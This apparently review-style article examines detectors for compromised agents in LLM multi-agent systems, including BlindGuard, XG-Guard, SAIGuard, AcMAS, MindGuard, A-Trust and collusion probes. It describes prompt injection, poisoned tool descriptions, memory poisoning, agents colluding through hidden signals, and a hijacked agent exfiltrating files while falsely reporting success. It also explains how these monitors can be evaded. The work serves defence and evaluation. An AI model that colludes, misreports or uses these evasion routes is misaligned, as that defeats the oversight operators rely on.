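BlindGuard's score measures how much agents agree with each other, so it can flag an honest agent that disagrees with compromised ones. If an attacker controls the three identical agents in the four-agent example, the scores don't change. The compromised agents still score −0.75 and the honest one still scores −0.25, so BlindGuard flags the honest agent. Training on normal runs doesn't solve this, because the final score still compares the agents only with each other.

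In a group of eight agents with three attackers, being in the majority protects the honest agents as long as they agree with each other. If the five honest agents' vectors are identical and at right angles to the attackers' vectors, each honest agent scores −5/8 and each attacker scores −3/8, so BlindGuard correctly flags the attackers.

But attackers can evade detection without a majority if the honest agents disagree with each other. Suppose any two of the five honest agents have a similarity of only 0.3. Each honest agent then scores −(1 + 4 × 0.3) ÷ 8 = −0.275, while each of the three attackers still scores −0.375, so every honest agent looks more suspicious than any attacker.

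A detector can flag honest agents and miss attackers because honest agents reason in different ways. Miao and colleagues describe a run in which agents estimated the probability that a student would have to hand in his homework. BlindGuard flagged some honest agents because they used an unusual format or made an extra assumption. It missed attackers who stayed on topic and raised plausible doubts, for example that substitute teachers often collect homework too.

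BlindGuard cannot identify the compromised agent in a system of only two, like Microsoft's example with a research agent and an email agent. Both agents always receive the same score, −(1 + sim) ÷ 2, where sim is the similarity between them.

Miao and colleagues tested one form of collusion. They told one compromised agent to begin its answer with something unrelated to the question, as a decoy, while the other attackers argued more subtly for the wrong answer. The table gives the attack success rate after three rounds in three of the networks.

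| Network | No defense | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 31.8% | 20.0% | 19.3% |
| Star | 35.7% | 20.0% | 17.3% |
| Random | 30.8% | 19.7% | 17.6% |

Miao and colleagues write that BlindGuard also had a higher AUC than G-Safeguard in this test, but they give no figures. The decoy also had little chance of working. BlindGuard flags three agents and there were three attackers, so flagging the decoy still left enough flags for the other two. A decoy would be more useful against a detector that flags only the most suspicious agent. Only three of the eight agents were attackers, so the test also doesn't cover a case in which most agents are compromised. In a separate test, attackers that imitated correct reasoning did not lower BlindGuard's AUC much.

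### Adding words and the theme of the discussion

An embedding of a whole response can hide a short malicious passage. If an agent writes 200 ordinary words and then asks another agent to look up a customer's personal details, the request has little effect on the embedding. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents XG-Guard, which embeds each token (a word or part of a word) as well as the whole response.

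XG-Guard passes both kinds of embedding through graph neural networks, then adds each agent's original embedding back to the result. This keeps averaging with neighbors from hiding an unusual agent. XG-Guard then averages the representations of all the agents to get the "theme" of the discussion. An agent's anomaly score is its distance from the theme. Because XG-Guard calculates a new theme for each discussion, it doesn't need a fixed description of what agents normally talk about.

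Like BlindGuard, XG-Guard trains only on normal runs. It pairs the agents of one discussion with the theme of another, rather than adding noise, and learns to give the mismatched pairs high scores. It therefore learns mainly to detect text that doesn't fit the discussion. A poisoned instruction about the documents under discussion would be harder to detect.

#### Combining the two scores

The score for whole responses and the score for tokens can contradict each other. A few striking words from an attacker can pull the token-level theme toward the attacker, and the honest agents then appear to be the outliers. XG-Guard corrects for this by weighting the token score with the covariance of the two scores, which is negative when they rank the agents in opposite orders:

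s = s(response) + Cov(s(response), s(token)) · s(token)

Suppose that, after scaling, three honest agents each have a response score of −0.58 and an attacker has 1.73. Their token scores are the opposite, 0.58 for each honest agent and −1.73 for the attacker. A simple average gives all four agents a score of 0, so the attacker can't be distinguished from the honest agents. Because the covariance between the two sets of scores is −1, the formula reverses the sign of the token scores before adding them to the response scores. This gives each honest agent a score of about −1.2 and the attacker about 3.5.

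In Pan and colleagues' tests on tool attacks, XG-Guard had an AUC of 98.7 to 99.6% with this correction. With a simple average of the two scores instead, AUC fell to between 47 and 48%, slightly below chance. When XG-Guard scored only whole responses, its AUC was 90.7%.

The formula uses the response score whenever the two scores disagree. If most of the agents are attackers, both themes shift toward them and both scores wrongly identify the honest agents as compromised. Because the scores agree, the formula can't correct the error. Pan and colleagues explicitly assume that most agents in a discussion are harmless.

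#### Results and explanations

Pan and colleagues ran all three detectors on the same attacks. Each range covers the four network shapes. G-Safeguard had the advantage of labeled attacks.

| Attack | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, common sense | 98.2–100% | 75.1–83.6% | 87.1–91.1% |
| Prompt injection, exam knowledge | 98.2–99.6% | 81.3–84.4% | 92.0–95.1% |
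| Prompt injection, mathematics | 97.8–99.1% | 56.0–74.2% | 97.3–98.7% |
| Tool attack | 97.8–100% | 80.4–94.2% | 98.7–99.6% |
| Memory attack, retrieved documents | 97.8–100% | 75.6–87.1% | 98.7–99.6% |
| Memory attack, common sense | 95.1–96.0% | 71.1–78.2% | 90.7–96.0% |

XG-Guard uses no labels and performs almost as well as G-Safeguard, but two of its results fall below the 90% that the paper claims for all settings. By the same calculation as before, its lowest AUC, 87.1%, means it found about 84% of the attackers.

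Pan and colleagues weakened the comparison by using different training settings for different attack data sets, including a learning rate ten times lower for one of the memory attacks. A company preparing for an unknown attack could not choose its settings this way.

XG-Guard can also show an analyst which words raised the score. In the published examples, it highlighted phrases such as "should be accepted as accurate" and "find the personal details". It sometimes highlighted punctuation marks, because a punctuation mark's embedding reflects the words around it. The highlights still show an analyst where to start investigating, unlike a single score for the agent.

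### Simulating a message before delivery

The three detectors described so far run only after agents have written their responses, and by then a compromised agent may already have sent a file. SAIGuard, which Shi and colleagues published in June 2026, instead estimates, before the recipient reads a message, how that message would affect the system.

SAIGuard works in four steps:

1. It embeds each agent's role, memory, tools and history, and attaches the new message's embedding to the recipient.
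2. A graph neural network with two layers estimates how the message would affect the other agents. Each layer stands for one round of communication.
3. A decoder trained on normal runs tries to reconstruct the resulting state of each agent and of the whole system.
4. If the reconstruction error for the system or for any agent exceeds a threshold, SAIGuard treats the message as risky and blocks or replaces it.

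The simulation is a quick approximation of how information spreads. It doesn't run the agents' language models or tools, so it cannot predict whether a particular sentence will persuade the email agent to attach a payroll file.

#### Setting the threshold

Denning's test used the mean and standard deviation of past values. SAIGuard uses the median, and measures spread by the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the values from their own median:

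threshold = median + k × 1.4826 × MAD

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the errors follow a normal distribution. Shi and colleagues set k to 3. Suppose five normal runs have reconstruction errors of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, with a median of 1.2. The distances from the median are 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, so the MAD is 0.1. The threshold is 1.2 + 3 × 1.4826 × 0.1, or about 1.64.

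The median makes the threshold robust to a bad training run. If the last error were 10 instead of 1.4, perhaps because the training data included an attack, the median, the MAD and the threshold would all stay the same. A threshold of the mean plus three standard deviations would rise to about 13.5, and the detector would accept almost anything.

A threshold at k = 3 still produces false alarms. With normally distributed errors, a harmless value exceeds it 0.135% of the time. Checking eight agents and one system score takes nine comparisons per round, or 27 over three rounds. If the comparisons were independent, about 3.6% of harmless runs would trigger at least one alarm. Shi and colleagues found that detection worked best with k between 2 and 4, because lower values caused too many false alarms and higher values missed attacks.

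#### What the pilot shows

Shi and colleagues justify checking the whole system with their six-agent pilot, in which no agent deviated by more than 3.00% while the system's combined state deviated by 51.78%. They measured deviation as

‖s(attacked) − s(normal)‖ ÷ ‖s(normal)‖

A gap this large can arise when combining the agents' states nearly cancels them out. Suppose two agents have the states (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and the system's state is their average, (0, 1). If an attack adds 0.3 to the second number of each agent's state, each state changes by only about 3%, but the average becomes (0, 1.3), a change of 30%. The attack adds 0.3 in both cases, but this is a larger percentage of the average because the 10 and −10 cancel out.

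A combined state can therefore reveal a small shift that all the agents share, but it magnifies harmless shifts in the same way. The pilot compares an attacked run with a normal one but doesn't report how much two normal runs differ, so the 51.78% is hard to interpret.

#### Results

Shi and colleagues compared the detectors on eight agents with three attacks. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four network shapes.

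| Attack | No defense | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 19.3% | 9.4% | 12.5% | 9.1% | 8.5% |
| Tool attack | 54.1% | 18.1% | 28.1% | 17.5% | 9.6% |
| Memory poisoning | 51.2% | 39.7% | 39.8% | 39.0% | 3.4% |
| Altered messages | 14.0% | 2.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Average | 34.6% | 17.4% | 20.3% | 16.5% | 5.4% |

Most of SAIGuard's lead comes from the memory poisoning row. Without it, XG-Guard would average 9.0% and SAIGuard 6.0%. XG-Guard's result in that row is also surprising, because Pan and colleagues reported attack success rates of only 2.3 to 6.3% for it on the same data set. The two papers count success differently, and attacks succeeded more often in Shi and colleagues' version even without a defense. SAIGuard may also have had an easier task, since it could replace a malicious prompt before any agent acted on it,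 while the other detectors had to wait for a first round of responses.

In tests of memory poisoning, SAIGuard detected 99.0% of the hazardous messages, and 98.4% of its alerts were correct. If three in eight messages were hazardous, in line with the test setup, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 1%. In a deployed system where one message in 1,000 was hazardous, only about 9% of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

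When Shi and colleagues removed the simulation, F1 fell only from 98.7% to 96.0%, so the embedded messages and agent states alone were enough to detect most of these attacks.

SAIGuard compares messages with those from past normal runs instead of with those from other agents in the current run. It can therefore work without an honest majority, and it could in principle flag the poisoned summary in Microsoft's two-agent example. But its baseline can become outdated, just as a baseline of tool calls can. Comparing agents with each other avoids much of this problem but requires most of them to be honest and similar.

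### How the test design favors the detectors

In the tests of BlindGuard and XG-Guard, exactly three agents were compromised and the detector flagged exactly three. In practice, nobody knows in advance how many agents are compromised. A detector that always flags three would flag at least two honest agents if there were one attacker, and would miss at least two attackers if there were five.

The rule is most damaging when a run contains no attack. If 20 of 1,000 runs contain three attackers each, a detector that flags three agents in every run raises 3,000 alerts. Even if it ranks the agents perfectly, only 60 of those alerts are real, a precision of 2%. The same detector could still score an AUC of 100% in the standard test, because every run in that test contains an attack.

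Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard on discussions without attackers, using two sets of questions. On one set, the agents' accuracy was 90.0% without a defense and 88.3 to 90.0% with BlindGuard. On the other set, it was 100% with and without BlindGuard. They conclude that BlindGuard does not noticeably harm normal work. However, they measured whether the group still answered correctly, not how many honest agents BlindGuard flagged. When eight agents answer the same question, the group can lose three and still be right. But if a company has only one agent that can send email, a task that requires email can't be finished without that agent.

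Miao and colleagues also tried a fixed threshold in place of the three flags. On prompt injection, the attack success rate stayed about the same in three of the four networks and rose from 22.0% to 27.0% in the star network. On memory attacks, it rose from 8.7% to 15.0% in the random network and from 9.3% to 15.7% in the star network. They give the threshold as 0.5, but under the published formula three of eight agents cannot all score above 0.5, so this variant presumably used a rescaled score. They don't report its false positive rate.

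Quiz questions also make attackers easier to detect. Every agent answers the same question, so honest agents write similar text and an attacker who argues for a wrong answer stands out. Most working systems give agents different tasks. Anthropic's lead agent, for example, gives each subagent a different part of the research, so their reports should differ even when no agent is compromised. Wang and colleagues tested G-Safeguard on agents with different roles and correctly identified over 80% of attackers, but those agents were still answering the same quiz questions.

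The tests also proceed in rounds. In Wang and colleagues' setup, an agent acts only after every agent that sends it messages has finished, and G-Safeguard examines the whole group at the end of each round. In a company, an email agent may write to a research agent at any moment and wait seconds or hours for a reply. The detector then has no obvious time to compare the agents, and some of the messages it compares may be hours old. SAIGuard can check a message when it arrives, but its layers still represent rounds, and Shi and colleagues tested it on discussions in rounds.

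In most of these tests, the attack also had to appear in the messages, because its purpose was to make other agents repeat a wrong answer. A hijacked email agent doesn't need to persuade other agents of anything. It can send the documents to the attacker and tell the coordinator that the email went out, the same report an honest agent would write.

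## Detecting compromise from a model's internal activations

Even when a hijacked agent sends the same message that an honest one would, the computation behind the message may differ. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list in a series of layers. These numbers are the model's activations, and the software that runs the model can record them.

*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether activations reveal attacks that look harmless in writing. In one example, agents must answer whether hertz measure pitch. The attacker supplies a passage saying that pitch depends on complex hearing processes as well as frequency. The passage contains no command and could plausibly appear in a textbook, but it pushes the agents toward the wrong answer, "no". Xu and colleagues expected such attacks to change an agent's activations before they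 change anything a reader would notice.

### Distance from a normal prototype

Their detector, AcMAS, uses the activation in the model's final layer at the last token of an agent's response. Each token's activation draws on all the text before it, so this one list of numbers reflects the agent's whole input and response. AcMAS scales the lists from normal runs to length 1 and averages them into a prototype, μ. The anomaly score of an agent with activation h is its cosine distance from the prototype:

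δ = 1 − cos(h, μ)

AcMAS flags the agent if δ exceeds a threshold, by default 0.12, which corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose two normal runs have the activations (3, 4) and (4, 3). Scaled to length 1, they become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The prototype is their average, (0.7, 0.7).

- An agent with the activation (6, 8) has a distance of 0.01 and passes. Its activation is twice as long as the first normal one, but only the direction counts.
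- An agent with the activation (5, 0) has a distance of 0.29, and AcMAS flags it.

AcMAS scores each agent separately, so it needs neither an honest majority nor a map of the message channels. In systems that work in rounds, it updates the prototype after each round with the activations of agents it has just classified as normal, which could let an attacker shift the prototype. The score takes about 3 milliseconds to compute, or 0.22% of the time the model needs for a response. AcMAS can also correct a flagged agent's activations, but this takes longer.

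### Results against the graph detectors

Xu and colleagues used five datasets with three families of attack: stealthy prompt injection, manipulated tool results and poisoned memory. They compromised up to 40% of the agents. In the main comparison, the agents ran the open model GPT-OSS-20B, and the detectors included the graph detectors G-Safeguard and BlindGuard. The table gives F1 scores, with averages calculated from the published results.

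| | AcMAS | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronized rounds, average of five datasets | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Synchronized rounds, stealthy injection in common-sense questions | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Asynchronous, average of five datasets | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Asynchronous, stealthy injection in common-sense questions | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 |

The paper's main figures are 0.94 against 0.72 in synchronized systems and 0.93 against 0.38 in asynchronous ones, but the two comparisons use different baselines. The 0.72 is the average for G-Safeguard alone (0.71 when calculated from the paper's table), while the 0.38 matches the mean of G-Safeguard and BlindGuard. Against G-Safeguard alone, the lead in asynchronous systems is still large, at 0.50 rather than the reported 0.55.

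G-Safeguard's F1 was also erratic, with a standard deviation of about 0.3, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 for AcMAS. Yet its AUROC in synchronized systems was 0.91 to 0.94, so it often ranked compromised agents above honest ones. Part of its low F1 may therefore come from a badly placed threshold. Xu and colleagues chose AcMAS's threshold to maximize F1 on validation data with labeled attacks, so AcMAS, like LumiMAS, needs examples of attacks for this step.

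Detection accuracy stayed above 97% with four open models (GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B) and systems of 8 to 80 agents. Adding agents should have little effect on the accuracy of a detector that scores each one separately, but it increases the number of false alarms. AcMAS wrongly flagged 4 to 7% of harmless cases. Eight agents over three rounds require 24 checks. With a 4% false alarm rate per check, about 62% of harmless runs would raise at least one alert if the checks were independent.

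### Why asynchronous operation breaks the graph detectors

G-Safeguard and BlindGuard are designed for agents that work in rounds. In an asynchronous system, where each agent acts whenever its next task is ready, the two methods may combine current messages with outdated ones.

In the earlier example of a research agent, a summary agent and an email agent, each layer averaged an agent's number with its sender's. Suppose the summary agent wrote its summary an hour ago from a clean page, and the research agent has just read a poisoned one. If the research agent's number is 8 and the summary agent's is 0, the network averages them to 4, and the summary agent looks half compromised although the poisoned text never reached it. The email agent can also look less compromised than it is, if it acts on a poisoned summary after the research agent has moved on to a harmless task.

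On the common-sense questions, G-Safeguard's recall fell from 82% to 55% in asynchronous operation, and its false positive rate rose from 20% to 45%. At those rates, it is only slightly better than flagging agents at random.

Xu and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the graph detectors on asynchronous runs. If they didn't, the drop shows that a detector trained on synchronized runs fails on asynchronous ones, and retraining might recover some of the loss. The two modes may also have differed in more than timing. They write that they used the same roles, channels and attacks in both, but they also describe synchronized agents as typically sharing one prompt and asynchronous agents as having a prompt for each role. Different prompts would make honest agents' texts less alike, which would hurt BlindGuard regardless of timing.

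AcMAS uses a fixed prototype in asynchronous systems, where it reached an F1 of 0.93 on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning. In synchronized systems on the same questions, fixing the prototype lowered F1 from 0.95 to 0.87. The paper doesn't explain why a fixed prototype lowers F1 so much more in synchronized systems than in asynchronous ones.

### When a new task looks like an attack

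An agent's activations also change when its task changes. Xu and colleagues built a prototype from 100 normal runs on common-sense questions and applied it to two other datasets. At first, AcMAS flagged every harmless case, and they then added normal runs from the new dataset to the old ones.

| Normal runs added | False positive rate, tasks with tools | False positive rate, questions with retrieved documents |
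|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 100% | 19% |
| 200 | 16% | 7% |
| 300 | 7% | 6% |

The old runs slowed the recovery because they kept the average near the old task. According to Xu and colleagues, a fresh prototype needs only 50 to 100 runs. They chose the pairs of datasets whose prototypes were farthest apart, so an ordinary change of work would probably cause fewer false alarms. But starting a new prototype helps only if someone knows the task has changed, and an email agent that answers complaints in the morning and plans travel in the afternoon has no single normal task.

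### Reading an instruction and obeying it

The last token's activation reflects everything in the agent's input, including an attacker's text that the agent ignored. In Xu and colleagues' published example of memory poisoning, the attackers also had a different system prompt from the honest agents, one that told them to convince the others of their answer. AcMAS could score well by detecting that prompt, whether or not the agent followed it.

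In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this possibility. They had committees of three to eight agents, all running Qwen3-14B, discuss a case for four rounds and vote. Some agents received a secret instruction to steer the group toward a particular option. Others received the same instruction plus a sentence saying they had decided not to go along, and they refused in private messages. A third group had private instructions to coordinate for an honest purpose. AcMAS's code was not public, so Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt its detection step from the AcMAS paper.

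| Agents | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Followed the secret instruction | 88% |
| Refused the secret instruction | 85% |
| Coordinated for an honest purpose | 76% |
| Had no extra instruction | 19% |

The rebuilt detector mostly recognized that an agent had received a private instruction. A security team may want to know that hostile text has reached an agent, even one that refused it. The 76% figure is more troubling, because private instructions, such as the briefs from Anthropic's lead agent, are ordinary in multi-agent work. The test was also limited to one model and one type of attack, which Xu and colleagues had not studied. Its 19% false positive rate is well above theirs, so the rebuilt detector may not perform like the original.

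### Attention to poisoned tools

Attention is a more specific internal signal. For each token it writes, a model calculates how heavily to weigh every earlier token, and these weights give a rough indication of which parts of the input shaped the output. *MindGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, a different team from G-Safeguard's) used them to detect poisoned tool descriptions. In one example, a tool's description instructs the agent to read a private key file before creating any directory. The agent can obey without calling the poisoned tool, and OpenTelemetry's default fields would then not contain the description.

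MindGuard measures the influence of each part of the input on a tool call by adding up the squares of the attention weights. Squaring keeps many tiny weights from looking like one strong influence. A single token with a weight of 0.5 contributes 0.25, while fifty tokens with weights of 0.01 contribute only 0.005 together. MindGuard also removes tokens that attract high attention regardless of their meaning. It then calculates a ratio for every tool that the agent did not call:

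influence of the uncalled tool ÷ (influence of the user's request + influence of the called tool)

Suppose the request has an influence of 0.2 and the called tool 0.3. An uncalled tool with an influence of 0.05 has a ratio of 0.1, which is normal. A poisoned one with an influence of 0.6 has a ratio of 1.2.

With Qwen3-8B and a threshold of 0.9, MindGuard caught 91.2% of 68 poisoned calls. It flagged 0.9% of calls in which the model read a poisoned description but ignored it, and none of the calls with no poisoned description in the input. It distinguished following a poisoned description from only reading one far better than the rebuilt AcMAS did, although the two were tested on different models and attacks. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raised the detection rate to 97.1%, but MindGuard then flagged 13.1% of calls with an ignored description.

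The paper's abstract reports an average precision (a summary of precision over all thresholds) of 94 to 99% across models. The harmless cases behind that range contained no poisoned descriptions. When they included poisoned descriptions that the model ignored, average precision was 82 to 98%. For at least 95% of the poisoned calls it caught, MindGuard also identified the tool whose description was poisoned.

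The ratio covers only tools that the agent did not call, so it would not flag Microsoft's poisoned web page, which a tool call returned. Strong attention to tool results is often legitimate, for example when the agent copies an address from a contact list. *ChainWatch* (2026) points out that MindGuard's evaluation did not include attacks spread over several steps.

### Attention to messages

*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduces A-Trust, a method that uses attention to assess messages between agents. A-Trust passes each message through Llama 3.1 8B and records how much attention the message receives from each of the model's 32 attention heads, parallel units that calculate separate weights. Six small classifiers use these 32 numbers to estimate whether the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. If the classifier for factual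 accuracy is uncertain, a second model checks the claim with a web search.

A-Trust detected 77 to 90% of malicious messages, depending on the attack, the type of question and the network. Prompting a language model to rate the same six qualities detected 50 to 68%. A-Trust also flagged 7 to 10% of messages in runs without an attack, but this figure covers only questions that the agents answered correctly, so the false positive rate across all harmless work may be higher.

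Another experiment tested a rule that removes an agent if A-Trust flags more than 80% of its messages over the latest 20 questions. The rule found every attacker and removed no honest agents. It suits agents that misbehave constantly, but a hijacked email agent that sends one malicious message would stay far below 80%. A fluent, relevant message claiming that the user has approved a new recipient could also pass A-Trust's six checks, because a web search can't verify the approval.

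### Probes for collusion and injection

A probe is a small classifier that learns from labeled examples which activations accompany a certain behavior. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to detect collusion, in which agents secretly work together toward an outcome their operator has not approved. The probes were trained on committee discussions and tested on blackjack games in which agents passed card counts through hidden signals in public messages. On each of four open models, the best way of combining the agents' probe scores reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Given the transcripts and examples from the probes' training data, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 colluding runs. The probes generalized only partly to collusion that agents had developed without being told to.

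Mohsin and Rahman trained the same kind of probe on their committees. It could not distinguish agents that followed the secret instruction from those that refused it (AUROC 0.46). When they added agents that had refused to the training data, labeled as harmless, the new probe separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 once they removed the instruction and private messages from the input.

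To isolate the decision, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical prompts and let each one choose whether to collude. A probe trained on these choices still reached 0.73 without the instruction. At a false positive rate of 1%, a version of the probe caught 45% of attempts before the vote. That result is modest, but the best detector they could build from public positions caught only 5%, and in 57% of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the secret goal.

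Probes for prompt injection have a similar weakness. Earlier researchers reported AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 for agents in long conversations. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that simple statistics about the conversation, mainly the step's position, achieved AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98 in the usual test. Probes trained in the usual way also flagged most harmless cases that resembled an attack.

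How well a probe detects a hijacked agent also depends on where it reads the activations. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) reports that activations at the tool-input position identify hijacked agents better than those at the function call. Reading them there would let a company stop the agent before it acts.

### Who can use these detectors

AcMAS, MindGuard and the probes need access to the internals of the model that runs the agent. A company that uses a closed model through an API receives the model's text but not its activations or attention weights. The company can still use detectors that read tool calls, such as Zavrak's, or run A-Trust, which analyzes messages with a separate open model.

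The provider of a closed model can monitor the model's activations. Anthropic, for example, runs prompt-injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products, according to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. Anthropic's customers can't adjust or test these probes. Xu and colleagues argue that companies often keep sensitive work on open models they run locally, where they could use AcMAS. If the email agent in Microsoft's example were the only one running locally, AcMAS could monitor it but not the research agent that read the poisoned page.

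Each model also needs its own prototype and threshold, because a given position in the activations doesn't mean the same thing in different models. Replacing a model therefore means collecting normal runs again. Xu and colleagues tested AcMAS only on systems where all agents used the same model.

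## From anomaly score to alert and response

Someone has to decide how high an anomaly score must be to trigger an alert, and what happens to the agent after that. Both decisions are difficult because attacks are rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs with 20 attacks, three of every four alerts were false. If only one run in 100,000 were an attack, the same detector would raise thousands of false alerts for each real one.

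### The base rate

The share of alerts that are real (precision) follows from Bayes' rule. Let I mean that a case is an intrusion and A that the detector raises an alert. P(I) is the base rate, the share of all cases that are intrusions. Recall is then P(A|I), and the false positive rate is P(A|¬I). Real alerts make up P(I) · P(A|I) of all cases, and false alerts make up P(¬I) · P(A|¬I), so precision is

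P(I|A) = P(I) · P(A|I) ÷ [P(I) · P(A|I) + P(¬I) · P(A|¬I)]

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson used this formula to argue that false alarms limit an intrusion detection system more than missed attacks do. The base-rate fallacy means ignoring P(I) when judging a test result. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive far outnumber sick people who do.

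Axelsson's main case is a small office network that writes 1,000,000 audit records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. The base rate is 20 in 1,000,000. With perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of the alarms are real. Lowering recall to 70% only reduces that share to 58%. Raising the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%, even with perfect recall.

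Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, so he drew on research on control rooms, such as those in power stations and paper mills. That research suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false.

The same calculation applies to AI agents. Salesforce, a business software company, reports about 1.8 million prompts a day on its agent platform. Nobody has published how many of them are malicious, so this example uses 18, or one in 100,000. A detector with 90% recall would catch about 16 of them. The table shows what happens to the other alerts.

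| False positive rate | False alerts a day | Real alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18,000 | 16 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,800 | 16 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 180 | 16 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 18 | 16 | 47% |

If an analyst needs 20 minutes for each alert, the alerts in the first row would take about 750 people a day to review. To keep the total under 30 alerts without losing any real ones, the detector could raise at most 13 or 14 false alerts, a false positive rate below about 8 in a million.

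None of the experiments on agent detectors comes close to showing such a rate, partly because the tests are too small. If a detector raises no false alarms in n independent harmless cases, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is about 3 ÷ n. A test would need about 375,000 harmless cases without a false alarm to show a rate below 8 in a million. Agent-Sentry's collection had 3,299 harmless sessions. A detector that raised no false alarms on any of them could still raise up to about 1,600 a day at Salesforce's volume.

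The permissible false positive rate also depends on what counts as one case. If the detector scores sessions of ten prompts instead of single prompts, there are only 180,000 cases a day, and the rate rises to about 77 in a million. A detector that checks every agent and every message in a multi-agent system has many more cases, so it needs a lower rate for each check.

### Salesforce's thirty alerts a day

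*1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (Rittinghouse and Huang, 2026), a conference talk given in March, describes how Salesforce reduces 1.8 million daily prompts to fewer than 30 alerts. The prompts come from Agentforce, the platform on which Salesforce's customers build their own agents. The detector uses records of what the agents do rather than the prompts themselves, because the prompts are customer data.

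A third-party summary of the transcript, also titled *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, gives the method in some detail. More than 12,000 agents are active each day, and customers build them for different purposes, so Salesforce can't write one set of rules for all of them. The detector instead compares each session with three baselines: one for the user, one for the agent and one for the customer's organization. It measures:

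- how many database calls the agent makes in a session
- what proportion of the available data it reads
- how rarely agents use the columns it reads, and whether it has used them before
- whether any of the fields contain personal data

The detector expresses each deviation in standard deviations, much as Denning's test did, and combines the results. It updates the baselines daily. The team expects many false alarms during about the first 14 days after a new agent starts running.

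Combining three baselines helps because a session is unlikely to exceed all three by chance. If each had a false positive rate of 1% and the errors were independent, all three would be wrong together in one session in a million. The errors aren't independent, though, because one unusually large but legitimate query counts toward the user's, the agent's and the organization's totals. If the three errors always coincided, the combined rate would still be 1%.

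According to the talk, Salesforce's engineering logs at first recorded what had happened but not which user or agent had caused it, so the team could not distinguish a heavy user from a compromised agent. The team also built a measure of how complex each database query was, because it expected thieves to write complex queries. But the agents write the queries, so complexity mostly reflected how a customer had designed its agent. The team abandoned the measure for this reason, and a simple count of calls worked better.

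*When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Huang, 2026) presents a related proof of concept that did use query wording, along with more than 30 other features and warnings from content filters. It groups agents with similar behavior and looks for those that deviate significantly. Salesforce notes in a blog post on analyzing its logs that anomaly detection works best when behavior is consistent and predictable.

#### What the alert count leaves open

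Rittinghouse and Huang did not publish recall or a false positive rate for the production system. At the time of the talk, the team was still scoring past alerts to find out how many were correct. The summary calls the ratio of prompts to alerts, about 60,000 to 1, a signal-to-noise ratio, but calculating a signal-to-noise ratio would require knowing how many alerts were correct.

Operators also partly choose how many alerts they get. According to *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, the team simulates different sets of features and tunes the detector toward a desired volume of alerts. Any detector can produce 30 alerts a day if its operator sets the threshold high enough, and so can a program that picks sessions at random. If there were 18 attacks a day, 30 alerts could include 16 of them or none, so the number of alerts doesn't measure how well the detector finds attacks.

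A lack of complaints about missed attacks would not show that the detector catches them either. Axelsson points out that when intrusions are rare, the absence of an alarm is nearly always correct, regardless of recall. If 18 of the prompts were malicious, a detector that never raised an alert would still classify 99.999% of all prompts correctly.

The figure does show that a small team can review the output by hand, which wouldn't be possible with a 1% false positive rate at this scale. Salesforce plans to have its own testers attack agents in a controlled environment, which may make it possible to measure recall, though only for the attacks the testers thought of.

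### A statistical pass followed by a language model

Salesforce's detector reaches a low alert count in one pass, while Google's Agent Anomaly Detection service works in stages. The service, which Google offered to selected customers as a private preview in September 2026, runs a check that needs little compute on all traffic and a more compute-intensive one on whatever the first check flags. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, statistical methods and small machine-learning models first pick out unusual sessions. A language model then reads each of these sessions and writes a verdict with an explanation. Where necessary, a third layer examines individual tool calls and the history of their parameters.

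Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives the example of an inventory agent whose user asks to see 100 items at a time. The agent calls its list_inventory tool repeatedly, moving forward 100 items each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalog. No call fails or breaks an explicit rule. The first layer flags the session because the calls are numerous and repetitive. The language model then classifies the pattern as systematic scraping and reports "Resource exhaustion" with Critical severity and 95% probability. It recommends limiting or blocking the tool for this user and checking who may download inventory in bulk.

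The second layer turns "too many calls" into an account of what the user was doing, which partly closes the semantic gap that Sommer and Paxson described. However, the same session could come from an employee taking stock at the end of the year. Only information about the user's job would distinguish the two cases, and the example includes none. Google Cloud's overview also gives no accuracy figures, so it isn't clear whether findings with a stated probability of 95% are right 95% of the time.

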